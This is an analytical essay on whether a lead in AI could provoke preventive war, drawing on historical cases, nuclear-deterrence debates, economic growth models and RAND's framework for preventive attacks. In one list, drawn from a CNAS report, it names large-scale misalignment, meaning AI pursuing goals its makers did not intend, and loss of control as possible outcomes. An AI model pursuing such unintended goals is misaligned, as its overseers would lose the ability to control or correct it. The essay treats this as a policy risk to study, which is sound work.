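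*How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) describes how Germany charged the French government 400 million francs a day in "occupation costs", far more than the occupation cost. Germany also fixed an exchange rate that greatly overvalued its currency. German buyers could then pay French firms properly, with French money. The payments rose from 19.5% of French output in 1940 to 55.5% in 1943, though these shares are somewhat too high because official output figures left out the black market. By comparison, the whole indemnity that France paid after losing the war of 1870–71 came to about 25% of one year's output.

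Funds from occupied and allied Europe covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs, according to Scherner and White in *Paying for Hitler's War*. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered about a tenth.

Conquest can thus yield a great deal even when the war that makes it possible ends in ruin, as it did for Germany. Liberman deliberately left out the costs of fighting and of retaliation by other states, and accepted that conquest is usually unprofitable once they are included. He measured the value of the prize, which states in the bargaining model weigh against those costs. If the prize is large, peace depends more on deterrence.

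Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, doubted that the finding applied to the most advanced economies of his time. He first questioned the choice of cases. A country whose people and army resist weakly is easier to conquer and probably easier to exploit, so occupied France is weak evidence of what Germany could have extracted from Britain. The only case after 1945, the Soviet empire, is also the weakest. One estimate put the empire's cost at up to 3% of Soviet output in 1980, with nearly two-thirds of the money going to Eastern Europe.

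Brooks mainly argues that conquest yields less now that firms spread production across countries. An invader could once seize a car industry more or less whole. If the engine now comes from one country, the body from a second and the transmission from a third, the invader gets only one part of the chain and has to buy or build the rest. Foreign firms will look for safer suppliers, and sanctions may cut the factory off entirely. Occupation also hurts research, because investors will not fund risky ideas if an occupier might confiscate the profits, and close supervision of skilled workers tends to discourage innovation. Brooks did not think any one of these effects was decisive, but he expected them to add up.

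Chip plants fit his argument well. Taiwan's most advanced factories need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, American software and thousands of experienced engineers. An invader who captured one intact probably could not keep it running for long. The chairman of TSMC, which owns them, said in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because an invasion would leave its factories inoperable.

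Data centres are easier for a conqueror to use. They need few staff, and with electricity the captured chips could run for several years before they became outdated. But the owners might disable the equipment before it was captured, and spare parts come from the same dispersed industry. An AI model is a file, so a thief can copy it without an invasion, and its owner can delete it or keep a copy abroad. A stolen model also works without its makers' consent, whereas the scientists whom the Soviet Union took from Germany after 1945 had to cooperate to be useful. Models therefore make knowledge easier to take but give a state little reason to conquer the country that produced it.

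Mines, power stations and land are closer to Liberman's cases, and AI could make them more profitable to hold. An occupier could use AI to monitor a hostile population, which Brooks expected to be costly, and use robots to replace workers who refused to cooperate. A copper mine in an automated economy might then be worth as much to an invader as to its former owner.

All this concerns a state that wants to gain something, but a state that fears a rival's lead in AI may benefit from destroying a data centre it could never use. Attacks in 2026 showed that data centres are already targets in war. Dispersed production gives less protection against this motive, and may add to the danger if destroying one essential factory would halt the whole supply chain.

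### When the leader can use force cheaply

Britain's lead over China in the First Opium War (1839–1842) came from its industry rather than the size of its economy, which was probably still smaller than China's. British merchants were selling opium illegally in China, and in 1839 the Chinese official Lin Zexu seized and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of it. Lin believed that Britain depended on Chinese tea and rhubarb, that its big warships could not operate in rivers, and that its soldiers would be helpless on land. The British government wanted compensation and better access to Chinese markets, and expected its navy to get both.

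In the First Opium War, the British had armed steamships, including the iron-hulled *Nemesis*, which could tow sailing warships upriver against the wind. Chinese war junks could not counter them. About 70 British troops died in battle and far more died of disease, while Chinese casualties ran to many thousands. In January 1841 negotiators agreed on terms, but Britain rejected them as too small a gain and China rejected them as too large a concession. The treaty of 1842 gave Britain Hong Kong, access to five ports and 21 million silver dollars.

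Chinese misjudgement helped to cause the war, but so did the size of Britain's technological lead. Britain could attack without losing much, China could not strike back at Britain, and no other power was going to intervene. Some British politicians objected on moral grounds, and the government survived a vote in the House of Commons by only nine votes, but that did not stop the war. Trade did not restrain Britain either, since it was fighting partly to expand trade. The lead lasted, and Britain fought China again from 1856 to 1860, this time alongside France. These wars are evidence against the claim that a large, settled lead in technology keeps the peace.

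### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. Some Americans saw at once that the monopoly would not last and wanted to preserve it by force. Leslie Groves, the general who had directed the bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to build atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten one to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic weapons. The historian Marc Trachtenberg later found that such thinking was surprisingly common among officials and officers.

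The government rejected it, partly because the nuclear lead was less useful than it looked. The United States had nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee estimated the effects of dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected about 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but not surrender, and thought Soviet troops could still advance into Western Europe. By then the American army had sent most of its soldiers home.

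American leaders also thought they had more time. In 1949 the CIA regarded mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. There was no obvious last moment to attack, and the Soviet test came before most officials expected it. Moral objections mattered too. NSC-68, a strategy paper of 1950, doubted that a surprise attack would bring victory and noted that many Americans would find one repugnant. That year President Truman publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators. The documents do not show whether those objections would have survived if officials had believed in a quick and easy victory.

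The American nuclear monopoly did not give the United States much power to coerce the Soviet Union. Stalin tightened his control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Aschenbrenner expects a lead in superintelligence to be far more decisive than the early atomic bomb was. If he is right, the precedent is less reassuring, because the bomb's limits helped make a preventive war unattractive.

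The case is also weak evidence that states that fall behind will show restraint. The Soviet Union used spies to speed up its own programme and did not attack American bomb factories, but it had no practical means of reaching them. A state that fell behind in AI today might be able to reach its rival's data centres with missiles, saboteurs or cyberattacks.

### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

Before China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, the United States considered attacking the Chinese nuclear programme and approached the Soviet Union about joint action, without success. That September, President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather see China test a bomb than start an unprovoked war.

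Five years later the positions had changed. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in a border river. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if his country destroyed China's nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union then had roughly 10,000 nuclear warheads and China perhaps 50, few of which could reach distant targets. Many Soviet leaders regarded Mao as reckless and feared what he would do with a larger arsenal.

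The Soviet Union never carried out the attack. President Nixon had told his advisers that the United States could not let the Soviet Union crush China, and American officials made their opposition known. Soviet planners could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, and a strike might have led to a long war against a country of about 800 million people. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet government intended to attack or only wanted to frighten China into negotiating. If it was a bluff, it partly worked, since China agreed to border talks that autumn. But the threat also gave Mao a reason to improve relations with the United States, and Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

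A lead of 200 to one was therefore not enough to make the Soviet Union attack, although it did tempt the Soviets to make threats. The outcome also depended on a third power. In a contest over AI between the United States and China, no outside state would have comparable influence over both.

### Israel's strike on Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that the reactor would give Saddam Hussein nuclear weapons within a few years and that Israel might not survive them. By then, Israel had possessed an undeclared nuclear arsenal for more than a decade. The heads of its foreign and military intelligence services opposed the raid.

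An attack was easier for Israel than it had been for the Soviet Union in 1969. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, was busy fighting Iran, and had a programme that appeared to depend on one visible building. Israel also had a reason to attack before the reactor was running, because bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material. Begin faced an election three weeks later and doubted that his opponents would act.

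Whether the raid worked is still disputed. It destroyed the reactor, but French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard for Iraq to use Osirak to make a bomb secretly. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that Iraq had no firm weapons programme before the attack and began a much larger, secret one afterwards. Iraq was close to success when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the effort. An attack on a data centre could likewise drive the victim's work into hidden or hardened sites.

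Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Neither Syria nor Iran had nuclear weapons, and both could do far less damage in return than China could in 1969. That may explain why they were attacked and China was not better than the size of the lead does. If so, an attack on American or Chinese AI facilities would be unlikely, except perhaps for limited sabotage.

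In each of these cases, the state with the technological lead was the one that used or considered force. The fear about AI is mainly that the state behind will attack. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 are closer precedents for that. Both chose war when they expected their position to get worse, and Japan attacked the United States, whose economy was about five times as large as its own.

### Twelve wars in sixteen transitions

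In *Destined for War* (2017), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison listed 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them, or 75%, ended in war. The exceptions were Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since 1990. Allison does not think that war between the United States and China is inevitable, but many readers have treated the 75% figure as something close to a forecast.

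The 16 cases are neither random nor independent, and even if they were, the true rate of war could plausibly lie anywhere between about 48% and 93%. Steve Chan and other critics have objected to how Allison chose the cases. Peaceful transitions are easier to miss than rivalries that ended in famous wars, because they may not look like contests at all. If Allison had missed 16 of them, the rate would fall to 37.5%. Several cases also involve the same powers fighting over related issues, and some rivalries lasted so long that a war at some point would not be surprising.

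Critics also dispute what some of the wars were about. Allison counts the war between Japan and the United States, but Japan was not close to displacing a country with five times its output. Japan's leaders were worried about oil and their position in Asia, which fits Copeland's theory better. All 12 wars began before any two rivals had nuclear weapons, and both cases since 1945 ended without a war between the rivals.

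We can also learn little from the count about the speed of a shift, which matters most in Powell's model. Most of Allison's rising powers gained on their rivals over decades, while the fear about AI is that power could shift within a few years. The closest parallel in his list is probably Germany's fear of what Russia would be able to do by 1917, which appears only as part of the contest between Germany and Britain.

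## Military and economic assessments of an AI lead

The nuclear monopoly of the 1940s gave the United States little power over the Soviet Union, partly because the country had too few bombs to be sure of winning a war. A lead in AI could bring just as little power, or it could become a decisive strategic advantage. The leader might find a way to disarm nuclear rivals, win wars that stay below the nuclear level, or outgrow every other economy. Each of these would take time, so the lead would have to last long enough for the state to use it.

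### Disarming a nuclear rival

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI will not free any state from the danger of nuclear retaliation. To escape it, a state would have to destroy its rival's weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them in flight. He considers both unlikely, even for a superintelligence. He also objects to arguments that grant AI any power the laws of physics allow, because no policy could protect against an AI that powerful.

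To disarm a large nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at nearly the same time. If the attacker has an independent 95% chance of sinking each of ten submarines, its chance of sinking all ten is only about 60%. Raising that to 95% would require a 99.5% chance for each submarine. In reality, one flaw could affect many attempts at once, which makes the overall odds harder to calculate.

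The attacker also could not rehearse. Engineers can test an air traffic system and correct its faults, but a first strike happens only once, so the attacker could not check an AI system's estimate of its chances of success. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book Fearon draws on, Edward Geist makes the stronger claim that combining data from enough sensors to track every weapon may be beyond any computer, even a quantum one, and that decoys can make the problem as hard as the defender likes.

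Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI will undermine nuclear deterrence. If it did, it could make a state unrivalled, according to the summary of their interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026). They think even a 95% effective first strike would be a huge gamble. If such a strike destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 600 warheads, roughly the size of China's in 2025, 30 would survive. If "95% effective" instead means a 95% chance of destroying the whole arsenal, the attacker would run a one-in-20 risk of retaliation.

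The networks that connect leaders to their weapons may be easier to attack than the weapons. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, notes that a command bunker 700 metres underground is safe from precise strikes, but its digital links are not. Fearon replies that states can isolate these systems from other networks and use printed code tables. He adds that an attack would probably disable communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links came back.

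A different weakness of missile defence is that nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. A state that feared a perfect shield could smuggle small bombs into a rival's cities or release underwater drones near the rival's ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, China could keep missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, and the United States could keep them in Lake Superior. Enemy warships could not reach them there, though satellites might still find them.

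These countermeasures would preserve deterrence but create new dangers. A bomb hidden in a foreign city could go off by accident or fall into the wrong hands, and a missile designed to need no contact after launch could not be recalled. Fearon accepts that such arms racing would be costly and risky. He also accepts that even a modest improvement in first-strike capability could make both sides more nervous in a crisis, although he thinks a planned attack without a preceding crisis is unlikely.

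### Whether defenders would have time

Fearon's countermeasures take time to build. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security leaders, describes how AI might remove that time. In its hypothetical case, undersea sensing starts advancing ten times as fast in 2030 and by 2040 reaches the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class missile submarines, which it expects to serve into the 2080s. In this scenario, before the last of them went on its first patrol, submarine detection would be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

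Pruet and colleagues describe a plausible path to this outcome. Superconductors can detect tiny magnetic disturbances from a metal hull, and they would be easier to use at sea if they worked at higher temperatures. Researchers were already using AI to look for such materials but had no confirmed breakthrough by early 2026. Pruet and colleagues do not forecast this outcome, and they stress that almost nobody has measured how much AI speeds up science.

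A tenfold increase in the pace of science would not make factories build sensors ten times as fast, and the defender could also use AI to make its submarines harder to find. Faster research is most worrying if only one side has it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* illustrates this with an imaginary version of the 1950s, in which the United States acquires a fully developed intercontinental missile while the Soviet Union still relies on bombers. American leaders would have been tempted to attack before the Soviets could spread their weapons across missiles and submarines. In reality, progress was slow enough for rivals to protect their forces, but they might not have time to do so if AI speeds up research.

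*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case against Fearon's view. Pimpale argues that the cost of intercepting missiles, not physics, has protected nuclear arsenals. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The side with the missiles can then always add more than its rival can afford to stop. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

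Pimpale imagines several huge projects running at once. Radar satellites would follow mobile launchers and detect the wakes of moving submarines. Laser satellites would look for submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow the ones they found. Tens of thousands of orbital interceptors would shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike. More accurate warheads could be much smaller, so he thinks a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and leaders might be less reluctant to order one.

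His evidence supports a smaller fall in costs than his example requires. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, but his example requires it to become 100 times cheaper. In the accounts he cites from two American rocket companies, research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall two- or threefold, and the rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing. This is possible, since a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand dollars. But manufacturing also includes welding, testing and raw materials.

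Cheaper hardware would not make the attack easier to rehearse, and the leader might have to disarm more than one country. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer essay by Pimpale, defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal without suffering unacceptable damage. The United States would not meet this definition if it could disarm China but not Russia. *An AI Capabilities Gap* is probably more convincing about the years before the projects are finished, when Pimpale expects frightened rivals to build more weapons, put them on higher alert and threaten the leader's satellites and chip supply.

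Other writers suggest different ways to overcome nuclear deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that small AI-steered drones might reach nuclear weapons and command centres especially quickly. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* concedes that a monopoly on power would probably require defeating nuclear deterrence, which it calls "a high bar", but expects superintelligence to offer several ways to do so. Fearon's argument that no attacker could be confident of success applies to these methods too. It does not show that deterrence would always hold, because a reckless leader might attack without being confident.

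### Wars below the nuclear level

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers also quarrel over places they might not risk a nuclear war to defend. A lead in AI could matter more in these cases. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, written for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, Weisiger (2025) nevertheless expects that the first country to use AGI in battle will gain less than most people assume.

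Weisiger first considers the advantage of making better decisions. In war, each side learns to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would often lose. When Germany defeated France in 1940, its plan depended on the French and British failing to notice the main attack in time. Had they noticed, they could have cut the German army off. An AGI system might have identified this plan as the best available, but it would still have been a gamble. Modern firepower also makes it dangerous for armies to gather for an attack, and dispersed defenders with several lines to fall back on can inflict heavy losses on any advance.

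AGI would also act faster than people, which might let it coordinate swarms of drones that overwhelm local defences. Weisiger expects the other side to adapt, as both sides have in Ukraine, where they jam drones and hang nets to catch them. An army that relied on AI would lose equipment constantly, so factory output would limit what it could achieve. He also thinks AI well short of AGI could give armies many of the benefits of speed, which would reduce the gain from reaching AGI first.

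Fearon likewise expects better surveillance and targeting to help defenders on land, because attackers must leave cover and cross open ground. But he sees two exceptions. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and the first state to apply AGI might seize disputed territory in the same way. AI could also help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A state that could protect its own networks while disabling its enemy's would have a large but temporary advantage.

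Weisiger's argument is strongest for two advanced armies that both have time to adapt. He accepts that the gap between these armies and weaker ones, which the Iraqi army had already experienced, would grow. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner predicts that armies would go beyond better use of existing weapons to entirely new kinds, some with thousands of times the destructive power of today's. Experience with drones and nets is weak evidence about whether armies could adapt to these new weapons. Weisiger and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about whether AI would improve warfare as it now exists or replace it before the other side could respond.

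Winning battles would not necessarily give the leading state control over the places it conquered. The United States defeated the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the political systems it wanted. Weisiger thinks AI propaganda might even strengthen resistance, because people who suspected a message came from an enemy's AI would be less inclined to believe it. He does not consider how much AI surveillance could help an occupier, and that help might offset this.

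### Outgrowing everyone else

A state could also gain a decisive advantage without fighting. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest of the world. It describes the administration's policies as groundwork for American AI dominance.

Suppose a state produces 25% of the world's output, about the American share. If it grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%, in ten years its output rises almost 14-fold and theirs by about a third, which brings its share to 77%. The table compares this with cases where other countries also reach 30% growth after a delay, and with a case where the leader grows by only 6.8%.

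| Growth of the leader and of other countries | Leader's share after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 30%, others 3% | 52% | 77% | 97% |
| Leader 30%, others 3% for 5 years and then 30% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Leader 30%, others 3% for 2 years and then 30% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Leader 6.8%, others 3% | 29% | 32% | 41% |

The result depends mainly on how long the others take to follow. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, compares the leader to a cyclist who reaches a downhill stretch first. The riders behind are still only a few seconds away, but the leader covers much more distance in those seconds. In the central scenario of the funder's economic model, delays in adopting AI leave average incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they would otherwise be.

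Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a lead could keep widening even if every country had the same AI. If AI and robots did all the work, countries could use their output to build more of them, which would produce more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy got larger. In the paper's simple model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so a country that starts with output *Y*<sub>0</sub> has *Y*<sub>0</sub> ÷ (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*) after *t* years, where *k* is a constant.

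In this model, if two economies that do not trade start with outputs of 60 and 40 and initially grow by 6% and 4% a year, the larger produces 69% of their combined output after ten years and 93% after 16. Soon afterwards the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so the model can describe only a limited period of growth.

Trade changes the result, because countries that trade share in one another's growth. If the United States, with 25% of the world economy, stopped trading with other countries, the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have that much. Forethought also considers it plausible that the United States could pass half alone, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A 25% share can't rise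 eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would bring the share to about 73%.

No country makes everything it needs, and the United States could not produce advanced chips without Dutch machines. Forethought accepts that cutting off trade suddenly might reduce output to a third of its previous level. But if growth were fast enough, the leader might recover within months and consider the loss worthwhile. It could also separate its economy gradually.

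The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI system might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, which would then build more robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales. Forethought concludes that outgrowing the world would take a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by an alliance against authoritarian states or by a small group that had seized power at home.

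A leading country might be able to make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed the rest while it was ahead would control almost all the energy in the solar system. Forethought is unsure whether a state with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of that energy, and leaves out the possibility that others would fight to stop it.

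### How much growth AI could bring

A growth rate of 30% is far from certain. A RAND model for 2025 to 2045 suggests that an economy of AI agents could grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one with narrower AI tools. If only the leader gained those 3.8 points and everyone else grew 3% a year, the leader would have about 32% of world output after ten years (see the table's last row). AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares nine sources of growth estimates, and the most sceptical describe an economy much like today's.

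Even if AI could do every job, growth would still need machines, energy and materials. According to a technical note by Coefficient Giving, the size of any economic takeoff depends on how much people invest, how fast machines wear out, and whether land, energy or minerals run short. An economy growing by 30% a year doubles in less than three years, so it would need to double its power stations in that time or use power much more efficiently. These limits might slow every country equally, or might favour countries with spare land and cheap energy over the country with the best AI.

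Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models when an early AI lead fades and when it compounds. Using AI widely teaches a country how to improve it, and better AI encourages wider use. But rivals copy the technology, and the leader runs out of new places to use it. If chips are plentiful, the lead grows when the product of the two reinforcing rates exceeds the product of the two opposing rates. If both reinforcing rates are 0.9 and both opposing rates are 0.2, the products are 0.81 and 0.04, so even a small lead would keep growing.

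A country could therefore pull away without an intelligence explosion, but this was rare in Sytsma's simulations. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the leader's head start and how quickly capital adjusted, the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In 96% of those runs, the technology lead also directly reinforced itself, as in an intelligence explosion. The gap closed in about a fifth of all runs.

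These shares depend heavily on Sytsma's assumptions. In his model, a technology lead feeds itself if one parameter is positive. He drew that parameter uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight assumed something like an intelligence explosion from the start. Someone who thought this unlikely could use the same model and find far fewer runaway leads.

Sytsma's results for late responses depend less on how often an intelligence explosion occurs. Once the leader was five times as rich as the follower, he let the follower try to hold it back by restricting its access to chips and slowing its construction. The strongest measures prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without an explosion but in only 12% of cases with one. A government that expected an explosion would therefore have reason to act early, like the declining state in Powell's model.

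### Turning output into power

Fearon doubts that even enormous wealth would let a state dominate a nuclear rival. North Korea has less than a tenth of the American population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. He compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win such a crisis, even if the other is much richer.

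This argument applies better to invasion and threats to a state's vital interests than to an arms race. Suppose that, in the 30% growth case, one of the other countries starts with 17% of world output, about China's share. The leader's economy is about one and a half times as large as this rival's at first, and 15 times as large after ten years. If both spend the same share of output on weapons, the leader could by then afford a $10 million interceptor for every $1 million missile its rival built, even if AI never made interceptors cheaper. The rival could no longer rely on missiles being cheaper than interceptors, though it could still use smuggled bombs or torpedoes.

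CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from a Washington research organisation, warns that AGI would not turn into geopolitical dominance automatically. A state would need to find valuable tasks for which it was cheaper than the alternatives. CNAS identifies five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
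- more influence over the information that people around the world see
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, or a loss of control over it
- political effects that follow from all this.

A state could gain power in some of these ways and lose it in others. If the leader lost control of its AI, its lead could become a weakness. Its measured wealth might rise while mass unemployment made it hard for its government to stay in office. Influence over information is also uncertain, since Fearon expects AI propaganda to leave people more divided and distrustful, and thinks it fanciful that propaganda could make a whole population think alike.

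Armed forces and companies also have to learn to use the technology. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is useless to someone whose "jaw is wired shut". The political scientist Jeffrey Ding similarly argues that in earlier industrial revolutions, the countries that spread new technologies through their whole economies gained more than those that dominated the newest industries. On this view, China could benefit more from AI than the United States even if American companies always had the best models. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might therefore choose to follow closely behind and have no wish to attack the American projects they were learning from.

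### How long a lead lasts

The American lead over China in AI seems to be short. A commentary in The Cipher Brief roughly estimates it at two to three months, down from more than a year, despite American controls on chip exports. The commentators also think China has an advantage in putting AI to use, helped by cheaper models and by developers around the world who build on models that anyone can download.

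China also has the researchers to keep up. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. China receives nearly 70% of AI patents, though many patents are worth little.

It is hard to stop ideas from spreading. Forethought notes that when OpenAI announced o1, a model that improved by reasoning for longer before it answered, a single published graph made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon made its own by copying and improving on American methods. Rivals can also buy access to a system and train their own models on its answers, or try to steal the system itself. They would still need chips to run it, so Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times as much computing power could make discoveries decisively faster. They do not think anyone knows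 yet.

AI-run research could make a short lead more valuable. Suppose technology advances at its ordinary pace for three months, its speed then doubles every three months, and the follower goes through the same stages three months later. By the end of the first year, the leader is moving at eight times the ordinary pace, and its three-month lead is worth two years of ordinary progress. By the end of the second year, the lead would be worth 32 years, longer than the technological lead Aschenbrenner ascribes to the American-led coalition in the Gulf War. If the speed levelled off at eight times the ordinary pace, the lead would stay at two years' worth.

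The calendar lag might also grow. One commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* pointed out that spying, leaks and copying happen at human speed, while AI-run research might not. By the time a rival had stolen a design and learned to use it, the leader could be several designs ahead. This applies less to a rival with strong AI, which could speed up its own copying.

Construction would probably be the slowest part of turning an AI lead into military power. The United States does not expect to launch the first satellite in its planned radar constellation until 2028, and one satellite can't monitor a whole ocean. A three-month lead would run out long before a country could build thousands of satellites and interceptors, unless AI also made factories many times faster or let the leader hold its rivals back. The nuclear and economic routes therefore both seem to need a lead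 of years or an extraordinarily fast industrial expansion.

An attack on computer networks would need much less construction, and a state could prepare it in secret. Pruet and colleagues warn that important discoveries might also happen inside a data centre with almost nothing for outsiders to see, so a rival government would be partly guessing how much time it had left.

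## Expert judgement and wargames on a strike against a rival's AI

A government that has to guess how much time it has left will act on its beliefs about AI, whether or not they are right. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked which beliefs would push it towards a preventive attack. The two RAND researchers later revised the paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They assume rapid progress towards AGI and study only its political effects, without estimating how likely AGI is.

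### When an attack would look worthwhile

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework:

- the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
- how well each type of preventive action would work
- what each type would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

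Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would lose 100 if its rival used a lead in AI against it, and 500 in a nuclear war. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival would do this, and that an attack would remove 40% of that danger. The attack is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20, so the state should accept at most a 4% risk (20 ÷ 500) of it ending in nuclear war. The table varies these beliefs and leaves out all other losses.

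| What the government believes | Loss if the rival abuses its lead | Chance that it would | Share of the danger an attack removes | Highest risk of nuclear war worth running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100 | 50% | 40% | 4% |
| AI shifts power only a little | 30 | 50% | 40% | 1.2% |
| An attack would achieve little | 100 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| The rival is hostile and an attack would work | 100 | 90% | 80% | 14% |

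The terms multiply, so one doubtful step is enough to make an attack not worth the risk. Missile strikes on a nuclear power's data centres would probably carry more than a 4% risk of nuclear war, though a cyberattack might not. Leaders who expect war anyway have more reason to attack, because they see the rival's lead as more dangerous and think a war now would add less harm.

Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops and adopts it first. Even then, leaders would have to believe they could use force without starting a general war, which might be as ruinous for them as the rival's AGI.

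A government will probably hold most of these beliefs at once if it expects an intelligence explosion, but may hold none of them if it sees AI as an ordinary technology. The risk could therefore rise suddenly if leaders came to expect an intelligence explosion. Drexler hoped the prospect of explosive growth would make leaders cautious, but it becomes a reason to attack if they think one state will keep most of the gains.

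Slow adoption would lower the risk, because a state that is behind can hope to catch up if companies and armed forces take years to put AI to use. Governments can also make attacks less effective by building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, which Burdette and Demelash recommend if AGI depends on enormous computing sites. An attacker's situation would then be closer to the one in the third row of the table.

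### The leader as the attacker

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which preventive pressure might lead to war and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, whereas much of the worry about AI and war concerns the state that is behind.

There are good reasons to expect this. A state that is behind would have to attack based on a forecast, before anyone had shown what AGI could do, whereas a state that already had AGI would know. Its AI might also let it attack with fewer resources or hide the attack more easily. It would be the stronger side, as the Soviet Union was when it considered striking China in 1969. On the other hand, it would have less to fear, since a rival that reached AGI second would only be catching up.

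The finding casts some doubt on Aschenbrenner's view that a large, settled lead would keep the peace. A monopoly on AGI lasts only until another state builds it, so the leading state might have to threaten or attack one state after another to keep its monopoly.

### What leaders believe

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller distinguishes strategic reality from leaders' perceptions of it. Fearon may be right that no AI could disarm a nuclear power, but leaders who fear that a rival is about to do so could still attack. Conversely, leaders who think of AI as a business tool may leave a rival alone even when its lead is about to become decisive.

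In 2026 many governments probably still underestimated how much AI could shift power. In October of that year, Rendall and colleagues expected policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remained theoretical, and did not think China was determined to race to build it. Delaney thinks, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence.

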